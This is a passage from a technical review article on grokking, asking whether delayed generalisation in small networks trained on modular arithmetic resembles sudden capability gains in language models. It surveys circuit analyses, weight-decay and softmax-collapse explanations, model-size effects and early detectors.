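# Grokking and sudden capability gains in language model training: are they the same kind of change?

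## What grokking is, and three meanings of "phase transition"

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples almost perfectly while still doing no better than guessing on examples it has never trained on. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen examples rises, in some cases to 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*, which studied small networks learning tables of arithmetic. The name comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it completely.

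Large language models also sometimes improve suddenly, both during training and from one model size to the next. Many authors put these gains in the same class as grokking. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), a study of how reasoning changes with model size, lists grokking and two kinds of sudden gain in language models as phase transitions. If these changes really are of the same kind, studying networks small enough to analyze in detail could help explain the gains of large models, and perhaps predict them.

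Discussions of the subject often confuse delays with jumps. A delay is the training time between when a network performs well on its training data and when it performs well on unseen data. A jump is a rapid improvement on some measure after a period of little change. A network can show either one without the other.

### The first experiment

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds it examples in small batches and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answers more probable. Each adjustment is called a step.

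Power and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, on division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, so the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Dividing 3 by 5 gives 20, because 20 times 5 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 3. With 97 possible numerators and 96 denominators, the full table has 9,312 entries. The researchers trained the network on a random half of them and used the other half, the held-out data, to test whether it could work out entries it had not seen. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 20 comes before 21. It had 2 layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols.

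Accuracy and loss both measure the network's progress. Accuracy is the share of entries for which the network's most probable answer is right. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the entries. Random guessing among 97 answers gives an accuracy of about 1% and a loss of about 4.6. Loss can show improvement when accuracy does not change. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a network whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test item. Its accuracy can stay at zero throughout if some wrong answer remains slightly more probable.

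In the division experiment, training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to 100% only near 1,000,000. Zhao measures the delay as the time held-out accuracy takes to pass a threshold divided by the time training accuracy takes to pass the same one, which is roughly a thousand here. The ratio changes with the threshold, so it is better treated as an order of magnitude.

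Held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and only then began to fall. Good results on training data with worsening results on held-out data are the usual sign of overfitting, where a network has adapted to the particular examples and missed what they have in common. Practitioners often stop training at that point, and if Power and colleagues had done so, they would have recorded a failure to generalize.

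Even grokking may be less sudden than it looks. Plots of it usually show training time on a logarithmic scale, where the interval from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is as wide as the interval from 100 to 1,000. A climb in held-out accuracy that looks steep on such a plot could have taken up most of the training steps.

A network can be almost perfect on the half of a table it was trained on and useless on the other half if it memorises answers one by one instead of learning the rule. Zhao illustrates this with addition modulo 5. Suppose the training data contain 1+2=3, 1+4=0 and 3+4=2. A lookup table of these answers and a network that has learned the rule both get all three right, but only the network can work out that 2+4=1. Accuracy on the training data therefore can't distinguish memorisation from learning the rule. Grokking looks like a late move from memorisation to the rule. To find out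 whether this happens inside the network, researchers study its circuits, the sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

### What lengthens and shortens the delay

The amount of training data strongly affects how long the network takes to generalize. Power and colleagues measured this effect on a different table, the 14,400 ways of combining two rearrangements of five objects. When the network trained on roughly 25–30% of this table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40–50%. These increases compound, so going from 30% to 25% of the table multiplies the time by about 5.4 (1.4⁵) to 7.6 (1.5⁵). The network still reached 100% accuracy in the end.

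The network took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps to fit the training data, whatever the amount, and tended to fit it faster when there was less. So as the amount of data fell, the delay grew almost entirely because generalisation came later. With more data, the training and held-out curves follow each other more closely and the delay shrinks. Grokking with a long delay therefore occurs only in a narrow range of dataset sizes, close to the smallest from which the network can still find the rule in the time allowed.

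The other main influence is weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the parameters. At the settings Power and colleagues used for most of their runs, each step removed 0.1% of every parameter, so a parameter would shrink by half in about 700 steps if the training data did nothing to maintain it. This favors solutions that work with small parameters. On the table of rearrangements, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most of the other changes the researchers tried.

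The division run that made grokking known, however, used no weight decay. Power and colleagues left it out to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. A theory in which weight decay alone drives the change therefore cannot explain this run.

On some tables, the network never generalised during training. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised its training entries but failed on the rest, even when trained on 95% of the table. The researchers stopped training after a fixed number of steps, so we can't tell whether the network would have learned the rule with more. The same uncertainty applies to any report that a network did not grok.

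### Three uses of one term

"Phase transition" comes from physics, where it describes changes such as the melting of ice. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how machine learning researchers adapted the term, replacing temperature with training time, learning rate or model size, and magnetisation with quantities such as accuracy. The term now has at least three meanings in machine learning.

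In one common use, a phase transition is a jump during the training of a single network. Grokking fits this description, as does the appearance of induction heads, which are components of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Held-out performance doesn't have to lag behind training performance, so a jump in both at the same moment also counts.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses "phase transition" in another sense, for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On its plots, performance stays near chance up to some model size, then rises well above chance. Each point is a separate model with its own training run, so the curve on its own cannot show whether any one run contained a jump or a delay.

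The physical meaning is the strictest. It requires an order parameter, a measured quantity that is small in one phase and large in the other, such as the magnetisation of iron. It also requires a control parameter, which the experimenter varies, such as the temperature or the surrounding magnetic field. The order parameter jumps in a first-order transition. In a continuous transition it changes without a jump, but the change still includes a mathematical singularity, such as a sudden change in slope.

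As Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains, no finite system can have such a break. The bulk properties of a material follow from its free energy F, and physicists obtain F from a sum over all the arrangements c that its particles can take:

Z = Σ exp(−H(c)/T), F = −T ln Z

Here H(c) is the energy of an arrangement and T is the temperature. In the standard models, the sum has finitely many terms when there are finitely many particles. Each term is positive and changes smoothly, so Z and F change smoothly too. Only an infinite sum can produce a singularity. A real magnet has a finite number of atoms, but the number is so large that its smooth change looks like a singularity.

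An experimenter can observe how a change sharpens as the system grows. In a small simulated magnet, the magnetisation passes gradually from negative to positive as the outside field reverses, and this curve keeps getting steeper as the number of sites grows. Other steep changes, which physicists call crossovers, stay rounded however large the system becomes. A curve from a system of one size looks much the same in both cases.

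Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this objection to machine learning in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, arguing that a steep training curve at a single system size does not establish a transition. They call for a size variable that enlarges the task without changing anything else, and for an order parameter taken from the network's internal representations, since accuracy does not measure how those representations are organised. They argue that the network's width, depth and parameter count are unsuitable as size variables because changing them changes the kind of system under study. Their test on modular addition, which varies the modulus, favours a transition over a simple crossover but does not determine which type of transition it is.

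The other two meanings are far from the strict one. Bi and colleagues use the fraction of the table used for training as the control parameter and measure in the final stage of training, so even a positive result does not directly concern the jump seen on a training curve. For emergent abilities, model size is already plotted on the horizontal axis as the control parameter. To test whether the transition sharpens with system size, a researcher would need a second quantity to represent that size and would have to redraw the whole curve at several values of it.

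### How language model pretraining differs

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of language model training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) list several ways pretraining differs from the small experiments, and conclude that the definition of grokking needs adapting before anyone can look for grokking in pretraining.

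The largest difference between the classic grokking experiments and language model training is repetition. The division network had 4,656 training entries. At Power and colleagues' usual batch size of 512, one pass through them takes about nine steps, so a million steps is about 110,000 passes. Most language models go through their training text about once. Each new batch is then mostly text the model has not seen, and the training loss on that batch is already close to a test on unseen data. There is no obvious moment at which the model has fitted its training set but not yet generalised. The model may still memorise some text in a single pass, because web text contains many duplicates, but it doesn't go through the long period of repetition in which the classic experiments show their delay.

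This contrast is weakening. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) links a shift towards reusing data to the limited supply of high-quality human text, and mentions that the model Phi-4 gained from up to 12 passes over synthetic data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, find that a second pass is worth nearly as much as fresh text. They estimate that, on a fixed body of text, a model with 127 million parameters can tolerate about 15 passes and one with 2 billion about 4. Pretraining on web text can still fairly be described as "mostly one pass", but this is no longer safe to assume for every model. Even 15 passes is far fewer than 110,000, although the comparison is rough because a large model may memorise a passage after far fewer repetitions than a small network needs.

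Pretraining also covers many tasks at once. A division table has one rule, which a network either has learned or has not. Web text mixes arithmetic, computer code, gossip and law in uneven amounts, with many errors, and a model may learn these parts at different times. The average loss can fall smoothly while a narrow skill improves abruptly, or while one portion of the data goes through a delay that the rest does not share.

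Evaluation also differs. In the division experiment, the held-out entries came from the same table as the training entries, and the network performed the same task on both. Researchers train language models to predict the next token, then test them on school mathematics, programming problems or general knowledge, often after further training in following instructions. If benchmark scores rise after the pretraining loss has levelled off, the lag might be the kind of delay seen in grokking, or it might equally arise because the benchmark measures something that barely affects the loss.

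### Four questions to ask of every case

The shape of a curve is therefore weak evidence that two sudden changes are of the same kind. Four questions give a better basis for comparison:

1. Is there a delay between fitting the training data and generalising to held-out data?
2. Is the jump still abrupt on a continuous measure, such as the loss or the probability of the right answer?
3. Does an internal mechanism change from memorising to general?
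4. Does the change sharpen as the system grows?

A change can be a phase transition in one of these senses but not in another. A language model might acquire a new mechanism abruptly without any delay, or its score might jump only because a benchmark gives no credit for answers that are nearly right. We also can't reliably infer a model's mechanism from its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes cases in which the components that carry out an algorithm change while the capability stays the same.

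Even the original experiment resolves only part of the list, though it clearly shows the delay. Held-out loss, a continuous measure, got worse for most of the time that accuracy was flat and began to fall at about the point where accuracy began to rise, so the late improvement did not come from marking answers simply right or wrong. Power and colleagues had only suggestive pictures of the mechanism. In a network trained on modular addition, for example, they could connect the internal representations of the numbers in a line by repeatedly adding 8, which hints that the network had learned an ordering it was not given. They ran all their modular arithmetic modulo 97, so their results cannot show whether the change would be sharper in a larger system.

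## What reverse engineering and intervention show in small networks

Power and colleagues could see that their network had ordered the numbers, but not how it used that order to find answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the whole computation for a similar network. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the addition table, or about 3,830 of its 12,769 entries. Each training step used all of these entries, so one step was one epoch, a full pass through the training data. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while held-out accuracy took around 10,000 epochs to rise to nearly 100%.

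### Addition by rotation

The network represents each number a as a point on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k, the frequency, is a whole number. Counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times and ends at the starting point. Adding the angles of two numbers therefore gives the angle of their sum's remainder after dividing by 113, with no separate division step.

The computation runs as follows:

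1. The input layer converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for b.
2. The middle of the network combines the coordinates, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). It adds up these values over several frequencies, and the total is the score, or logit, of that answer.

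A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or any number of full turns, which happens here when c is the correct remainder.

Addition modulo 5 is small enough to check by hand. Take 2 + 4, which leaves 1. At frequency 1 each unit is a turn of 72°, so 2 sits at 144°, with coordinates (−0.809, 0.588), and 4 sits at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The identities give:

cosine: (−0.809)(0.309) − (0.588)(−0.951) = 0.309

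sine: (0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.951

These are the coordinates of the point at 72°, which is where 1 sits. The scores of the five possible answers are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.809 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Total | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, with a lead of 0.69. Adding frequency 2 raises the lead to 2.5, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. Using several frequencies matters much more modulo 113, where at any single frequency two wrong answers score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

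Circles like these would also explain the ordering that Power and colleagues saw. With modulus 97 and frequency 12, adding 8 to a number moves it 96/97 of the way round the circle, to the point next to where it started.

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by deleting parts of the computation. When they kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the directions inside the network that carry those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 of random guessing among 113 answers. They found broadly similar results with other moduli, network depths and amounts of training data. The algorithm for tables of rearrangements is less settled. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) mentions two reverse-engineering studies of such tables that reached different conclusions.

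### The general circuit grows while accuracy is flat

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure the general circuit separately from the memorised answers in checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures for this.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the five frequencies from the scores. It falls as the general circuit improves, even if memorised answers still hide the improvement in the complete network. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only those five frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network relies more on the general circuit.

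| Stage | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The general circuit formed over 8,000 epochs, and neither the training loss nor the held-out loss showed it. During this time, the network shifted steadily from memorised answers to the general circuit, and the sum of its squared parameters fell. The circuit had formed well before held-out accuracy rose.

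Held-out accuracy probably stayed low because the memorising components produce wrong scores for entries outside the training set. The general circuit has to outweigh those scores before the right answer gets the highest score. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found that accuracy changes sharply with the relative strength of the two circuits, so a gradual shift between them can produce a sudden rise.

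This threshold effect may not account for all of the abruptness. The restricted loss curve bends at about the time grokking begins, and the sum of squared parameters falls faster during cleanup than before it. The internal change is therefore smoother than the change in accuracy, but not steady.

The two measures also have a practical limit, because a researcher needs the finished network to know which frequencies to keep or delete. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually build progress measures this way, analysing the completed mechanism and then applying the measure to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

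Another of their results shows that the jump can occur without the delay. When they gave networks enough training data, the gap between training loss and held-out loss disappeared, but both still dropped sharply some way into training.

### Why the general circuit replaces the memorised answers

After a network has fitted every training entry, it can still lower its loss by making its scores larger, because wider gaps between scores mean more confident answers. Larger scores usually need larger parameters, and weight decay pushes the parameters down. Varma and colleagues write the quantity that training reduces as:

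total loss = prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and α is the strength of weight decay. Suppose two circuits both fit the training data. One is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm. Training can then reduce the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. Consider what happens when a researcher adds one example to a training set of D examples. The general circuit already gives the right answer, so it does not need to change. The weight norm N_gen that it needs for scores of a given size is therefore the same whatever the value of D. The memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong and must add something to store it, so the norm it needs, N_mem(D), grows with D. For a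 handful of examples, memorising should be cheaper than building the general circuit. Somewhere in between, the two costs are equal:

N_mem(D_crit) = N_gen

D_crit is the critical dataset size above which weight decay favours the general circuit and grokking can happen. With less data, weight decay favours memorisation. The condition that sets D_crit does not include the weight decay strength α, so changing α should alter how long the shift takes but not D_crit. The argument does not give a numerical value for D_crit, which may be larger than the full table if the table is small enough.

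Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but the delay also requires the general circuit to form more slowly. Varma and colleagues showed this with a simulation in which two lookup tables stood in for the circuits and training could only change how strongly each one contributed. When the general table needed less norm but was slower to strengthen, the simulation reproduced grokking. When the two tables were equally fast, held-out loss fell together with training loss. When the general table was slow and also needed more norm, held-out loss never fell. They leave open why general circuits form more slowly in real networks.

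### Tests of circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues measured the weight norm needed for memorising by training networks on random answers, which contain no rule to learn. They measured the weight norm needed for the general circuit by training networks on large datasets and checking that the trigonometric pattern made up over 95% of the size of the scores. The memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, but the general ones did not. The results varied a lot between random starting points, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones.

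If the theory is right, a network that has grokked should also return to memorisation when its training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they reached 100% accuracy, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to almost zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They called this ungrokking. Changing the strength of weight decay barely affected the threshold size. Networks trained on nine other tables also returned to memorisation, and for most of these tables the threshold was again independent of weight decay.

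This is good evidence for the theory, because ordinary forgetting usually involves training on new material and gives no reason to expect a threshold independent of the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues call the threshold a phase transition, but they used a modulus of 113 for all their modular arithmetic, so we cannot tell from their plots whether it is a phase transition in the physical sense or a crossover.

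Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so the theory allows but does not require a network to end up with a mixture of both. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training entries, at least 6 ended with middling held-out accuracy long after fitting the training data. One run that partially generalised reached 83%. Others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising completely.

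In the experiments, the critical size also depended on the network's starting parameters. A network starting from random parameters needed about 2,000 training entries to reach 70% held-out accuracy, while one that had already grokked needed only 800 to 1,000 to keep that accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, since the starting point affects which circuits training produces. They do not know what algorithm the memorising circuit uses, and measure the circuit as whatever remains after subtracting the trigonometric pattern.

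A larger gap is that the theory depends on weight decay, while Power and colleagues' best-known run used none. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar effect, but they did not test this. They also point out that the theory needs two separate groups of circuits, whereas a language model has many groups, which differ in how quickly they are learned and how large their weights must be.

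### Creating a delay with larger initial weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) tried to produce grokking where it does not normally occur. For each fixed weight norm, they measured the lowest training loss a network could reach and the corresponding held-out loss. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm. Held-out loss was lowest within a limited range of norms and rose again at larger ones.

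A network that starts with a very large norm can therefore fit its training data almost at once, but it generalises only after its weights have shrunk. If weight decay is the only force acting on them, the norm at time t is:

w(t) = w₀ exp(−γt)

Here w₀ is the starting norm and γ is the rate of decay. The network generalises when its norm reaches w_c, which takes a time of ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, so halving the weight decay doubles that time. On modular addition, Liu and colleagues found that the time to generalise did scale as 1/γ over roughly two orders of magnitude.

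Their tests used three ordinary datasets:

- For handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the initial weights. The network fitted the training images quickly, and held-out accuracy improved much later.
- For film reviews, they used 1,000 examples and six times the usual initial weights. The network fitted the training reviews within 100 steps but only began to generalise at around 1,000. The later rise was less sharp than on arithmetic tables.
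- For properties of molecules, they used 200 training examples and three times the usual initial weights. Held-out loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps, although there was no weight decay.

With the usual initial weights, the reviews and molecules showed no grokking. Liu and colleagues also removed most of the delay from modular addition by starting the transformer with smaller weights and holding the weight norm constant. Training and held-out accuracy then improved together.

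Shrinking weights can't fully explain grokking on arithmetic, though. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay of the same strength as Power and colleagues. On its own, it would have shrunk every parameter about 3,000-fold over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, so gradients from the training data must have counteracted it for most of that time. Liu and colleagues propose that the network also has to learn a good arrangement of the numbers, which the training loss only weakly encourages. A poor internal representation might still give 95% accuracy on images, but it gives only chance accuracy on an arithmetic table.

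### Numerical failure in the softmax

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks grokked only with weight decay or some other method of restraining the parameters, but Power and colleagues' division network grokked without any such method. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the training set and a failure in the computer's arithmetic.

A network converts its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the right answer y the probability:

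p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_k)

The sum runs over all possible answers. Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. In the same way, when the right answer's score is roughly 17 points above all the others, the sum rounds to exp(z_y), and the probability becomes exactly 1 and the loss 0. The training signal from the right answer then disappears. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

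They tested the idea on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With larger training sets, networks began to generalise, then stopped when the collapse began. This happened later with more precise arithmetic and earlier with less precise arithmetic. With smaller training sets, the collapse came before held-out accuracy had improved, so the networks looked as if they could not grok.

Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

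s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

With this change, networks grokked on three common test tasks without weight decay, and their weight norm rose substantially as they did. Grokking therefore doesn't require a falling weight norm. This doesn't refute the circuit efficiency explanation, which describes training with weight decay.

The slower function prevented the collapse but did not remove the delay. Prieto and colleagues trace the delay to the period after training accuracy reaches 100%, when the easiest way to reduce the loss is to multiply all the scores by a constant. This raises the network's confidence in its answers without changing them. In many networks, scaling up the weights has this effect. They found that updates to the output layers became closely aligned with the direction that scales up the weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9, where 1 means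 identical directions.

To remove this effect, they changed the training rule. If g is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and θ is the list of parameters, the new rule uses only the part of g at right angles to θ:

g⊥ = g − ((θ·g)/(θ·θ)) θ

With this rule and no weight decay, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

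Changing only how the input numbers were encoded also removed the delay. Grokking experiments normally give each number its own input position, so a simple network adding two numbers modulo 113 has 226 inputs. Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, which makes individual entries harder to memorise. Training and held-out accuracy then rose together.

### Is the delay intrinsic to learning?

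These experiments suggest that a network can learn a general rule without first going through a long period of memorisation. Liu and colleagues changed the size of the weights, and Prieto and colleagues changed the update rule and how the inputs were encoded. In each case the arithmetic stayed the same, but the delay almost or entirely disappeared. A long delay seems to need both a task that is easy to memorise and something that slows learning after memorisation.

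The suddenness of grokking is a separate matter from its delay. Prieto and colleagues explain why generalisation comes late, but they leave its suddenness to future work. They also accept that part of the delay comes from "lazy" training, in which a network fits its data while its internal features hardly change. Nanda and colleagues found that with larger training sets, loss can fall sharply without any delay.

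The delay is a poor guide to what is happening inside a network. Two networks could learn the same circuit on the same task, one with a long delay and one with none, because their initial weights differed. So even if pretraining shows no delay, a circuit could still grow gradually in a language model before a sudden gain in capability.

### How model size affects the delay

If the delay occurs because a network memorises faster than it generalises, the network's size should matter, since it affects how fast the network can memorise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the speeds of memorisation and generalisation separately. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division, using ten prime moduli from 97 to 139 and ten random starting points for each combination of size and modulus.

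Their generalisation time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% held-out accuracy on division. Their memorisation time is the number of epochs a network of the same size needs to reach 99% training accuracy on an equally large set of random data. Random data have no rule, so the network can only memorise them.

The smallest networks failed to learn the table. Somewhat larger ones generalised with no delay, and a delay appeared in all ten runs only above a still larger size. Storage space alone does not explain this pattern. Song and Ye estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For modulus 113, the training half of the table amounts to about 43,000 bits if the answers are treated as random, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorise it. Yet networks with capacities well above the size of the dataset still generalised immediately, because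 learning the rule was faster than memorising the answers.

Both times fell as the networks grew, and memorisation time at first fell faster. The network size at which the two times became equal predicted well the size at which consistent delays began. Across the ten moduli, the rank correlation between these two sizes was 0.988, although delays began at sizes about 32% smaller than predicted. Ten moduli are a small sample, and the gap between prediction and observation changed with the training settings.

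Song and Ye fitted a formula to each time, where P is the number of parameters, p is the modulus and f is the size of the dataset divided by the network's capacity, both in bits:

T_gen = A p^(−0.452) P^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 exp(15.5 f)

A is a constant. As the network grows, f approaches zero and memorisation time levels off at about three epochs, while generalisation time keeps falling. The two curves can therefore cross twice. Memorisation is faster only between the crossings, so the sizes at which every run should show a delay have both a lower and an upper limit.

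This region narrows as the modulus grows. The formulas put it at roughly 250,000 to 5 million parameters for modulus 113, and roughly 500,000 to 4 million for modulus 139. A larger table takes up more of a network's capacity, so a network must be larger to memorise it quickly, but larger networks also generalise faster. The crossings should meet at a modulus of about 168, with a 95% interval of 149 to 193. Above that modulus, no size of network should show a delay in every run.

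Song and Ye then tested larger moduli than those they had used to fit the formulas. The region did become thinner, but they found five cases of consistent delay at 173, 181 and 191, past the predicted end. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried had a delay in all ten runs, though individual runs could still have one, as 30 of 190 did at 199.

The study defines consistent grokking very loosely, counting even a one-epoch delay if all ten runs have a delay. In 24 combinations rerun on different hardware, the shortest delay among the runs ranged from 0 to 16 epochs, or a few hundred steps at most, far less than in the first grokking experiment. The study also measured training accuracy with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but measured held-out accuracy without it. Scoring random data without dropout made memorisation 2 to 14 times faster. The trend with model size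 is fairly convincing, but the exact boundaries depend on the definition and the scoring method.

The thinning is also weak evidence on whether grokking is a phase transition in the physical sense. Song and Ye always trained on half the table, so raising the modulus from 113 to 199 also raised the number of training examples from 6,328 to 19,701. More data alone shortens the delay, and a shorter delay in a larger system does not show whether the jump itself becomes sharper.

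### Early detectors

Since the general circuit grows before accuracy rises, grokking might be detectable in advance without working out the algorithm. *Predicting grokking long before it happens* (Notsawo and colleagues, 2023) examined the loss landscapes of networks that grok and discussed oscillations during training. Varma and colleagues report that most of their grokking runs had no such oscillations, so a detector that relied on oscillations would have missed those runs.

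Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a detector that uses the network's internal representations of held-out examples. It groups the examples by their correct answer and compares the distances between groups with the spread inside each group:

ILDR = (mean squared distance between group centres) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own group's centre)

The ratio should rise when the network starts to represent examples with the same answer in similar ways. Golwala flags a network when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and counts a network as having grokked when held-out accuracy passes 95%.

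The main test was multiplication modulo 97 with eight random starting points. Grokking happened between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the flag came 500 to 1,300 steps earlier in every run. A flag based on falling weight norm always came too late, by 450 steps on average. A third, based on the slowly changing part of the gradient, ranged from 2,300 steps early to 6,500 steps late.

Golwala also tested addition and division modulo 97, and the table of rearrangements of five objects, but reports only one run for each. On the rearrangements, the flag came at step 5,400 and grokking at step 20,200. The weight norm, which was late on multiplication, also gave an early warning here, at step 7,600. Across these tasks, the flag's lead ranged from 9% to 73% of the time to grokking, so it is hard to tell from the flag alone when the jump will come.

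Golwala reports speeding up or slowing down grokking by changing the learning rate and weight decay once the flag appeared. These settings affect when grokking happens anyway, so this is weak evidence that the ratio tracks the cause of grokking. All eight multiplication runs went on to generalise, so they give no estimate of how often the flag would appear in a network that never generalises.

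## Theories of the delay, and tests of the physical claim

Circuit efficiency explains why weight decay favours the general circuit, but it does not cover networks that grok without weight decay or settle whether grokking is a phase transition in the physical sense. Some theories describe how a network changes during training, so they can explain a delay. Others predict which solution a fully trained network will have for a given amount of data, and these are closest to the physics of melting ice.

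### From fixed features to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trace the delay to a change in how a network learns. During lazy training, the parameters w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output for an input x follows a straight-line approximation:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

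The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly the output responds to each parameter at the start of training. In lazy training, these responses act as fixed features of the input, and only the weight on each one changes. In rich training, the parameters move far enough to change the features themselves.

A lazy network can fit its training data using the features from its random initialisation, but it generalises well only if those features suit the task. Kumar and colleagues propose that the memorisation seen in grokking is this lazy fit, and that held-out performance improves late because the network learns better features late. For this to happen, the network must start out lazy and its initial features must suit the task badly. The training set must also be large enough for the network to learn good features, but small enough that the network can fit it without generalising.

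They worked this out for a very simple network that groks:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The sum runs over N hidden units, each with its own weights wᵢ. The network has to learn y(x) = ½(β · x)², which depends only on how far the input lies along one unknown direction β. The number ε sets how well the initial features suit this task, because a squared target is easier to build from units that already contain a squared term. The number α scales the output.

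With D inputs, a network limited to its initial features needs on the order of D²/(2ε) examples to generalise, while one that learns features needs closer to D. For D = 100 and ε = 0.5, these are 10,000 and 100 examples, ignoring constant factors. If the training set size is between these two numbers, the network can generalise only by learning the direction β, which may happen long after it has fitted the training data.

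The scale α controls how long the delay lasts. When α is large, tiny changes to the parameters are enough to fit the training data, so the features have hardly changed by the time the training loss is low. In the experiments, raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay. At very large α, the network stayed lazy and ended with poor held-out loss. A smaller ε also lengthened the delay but lowered the final held-out loss, apparently because the network started with bad features and had to learn good ones.

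This network grokked with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, while its weight norm rose. The same happened with a two-layer network trained on 90% of the addition table modulo 23. Grokking therefore doesn't require a falling weight norm, as Prieto and colleagues also found.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the output scale, α, in networks from earlier studies. By changing only α and keeping the large initial weights, they removed the delay that Liu and colleagues had created on handwritten digits. Changing α also removed the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered. On this view, large initial weights cause a delay because they make the network lazy, and scaling up the output has the same effect. The theory does not predict when a network will generalise, and the role of the more elaborate training rules used in most grokking experiments remains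 poorly understood.

Later work extends this idea. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives two stages of training mathematically. The network first moves quickly towards the lazy solution, then drifts much more slowly, through solutions that all fit the training data, towards one with a small norm. *Position* (2025) studies simplified linear models of training and treats grokking as the result of a badly chosen starting point. Smaller initial weights, smaller outputs or larger target values can each put a network in the rich regime from the beginning.

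This theory does not require a phase transition in the physical sense, because the delay changes continuously with α. In this theory, a smooth change of regime is enough to explain why generalisation comes late.

### How general are these explanations?

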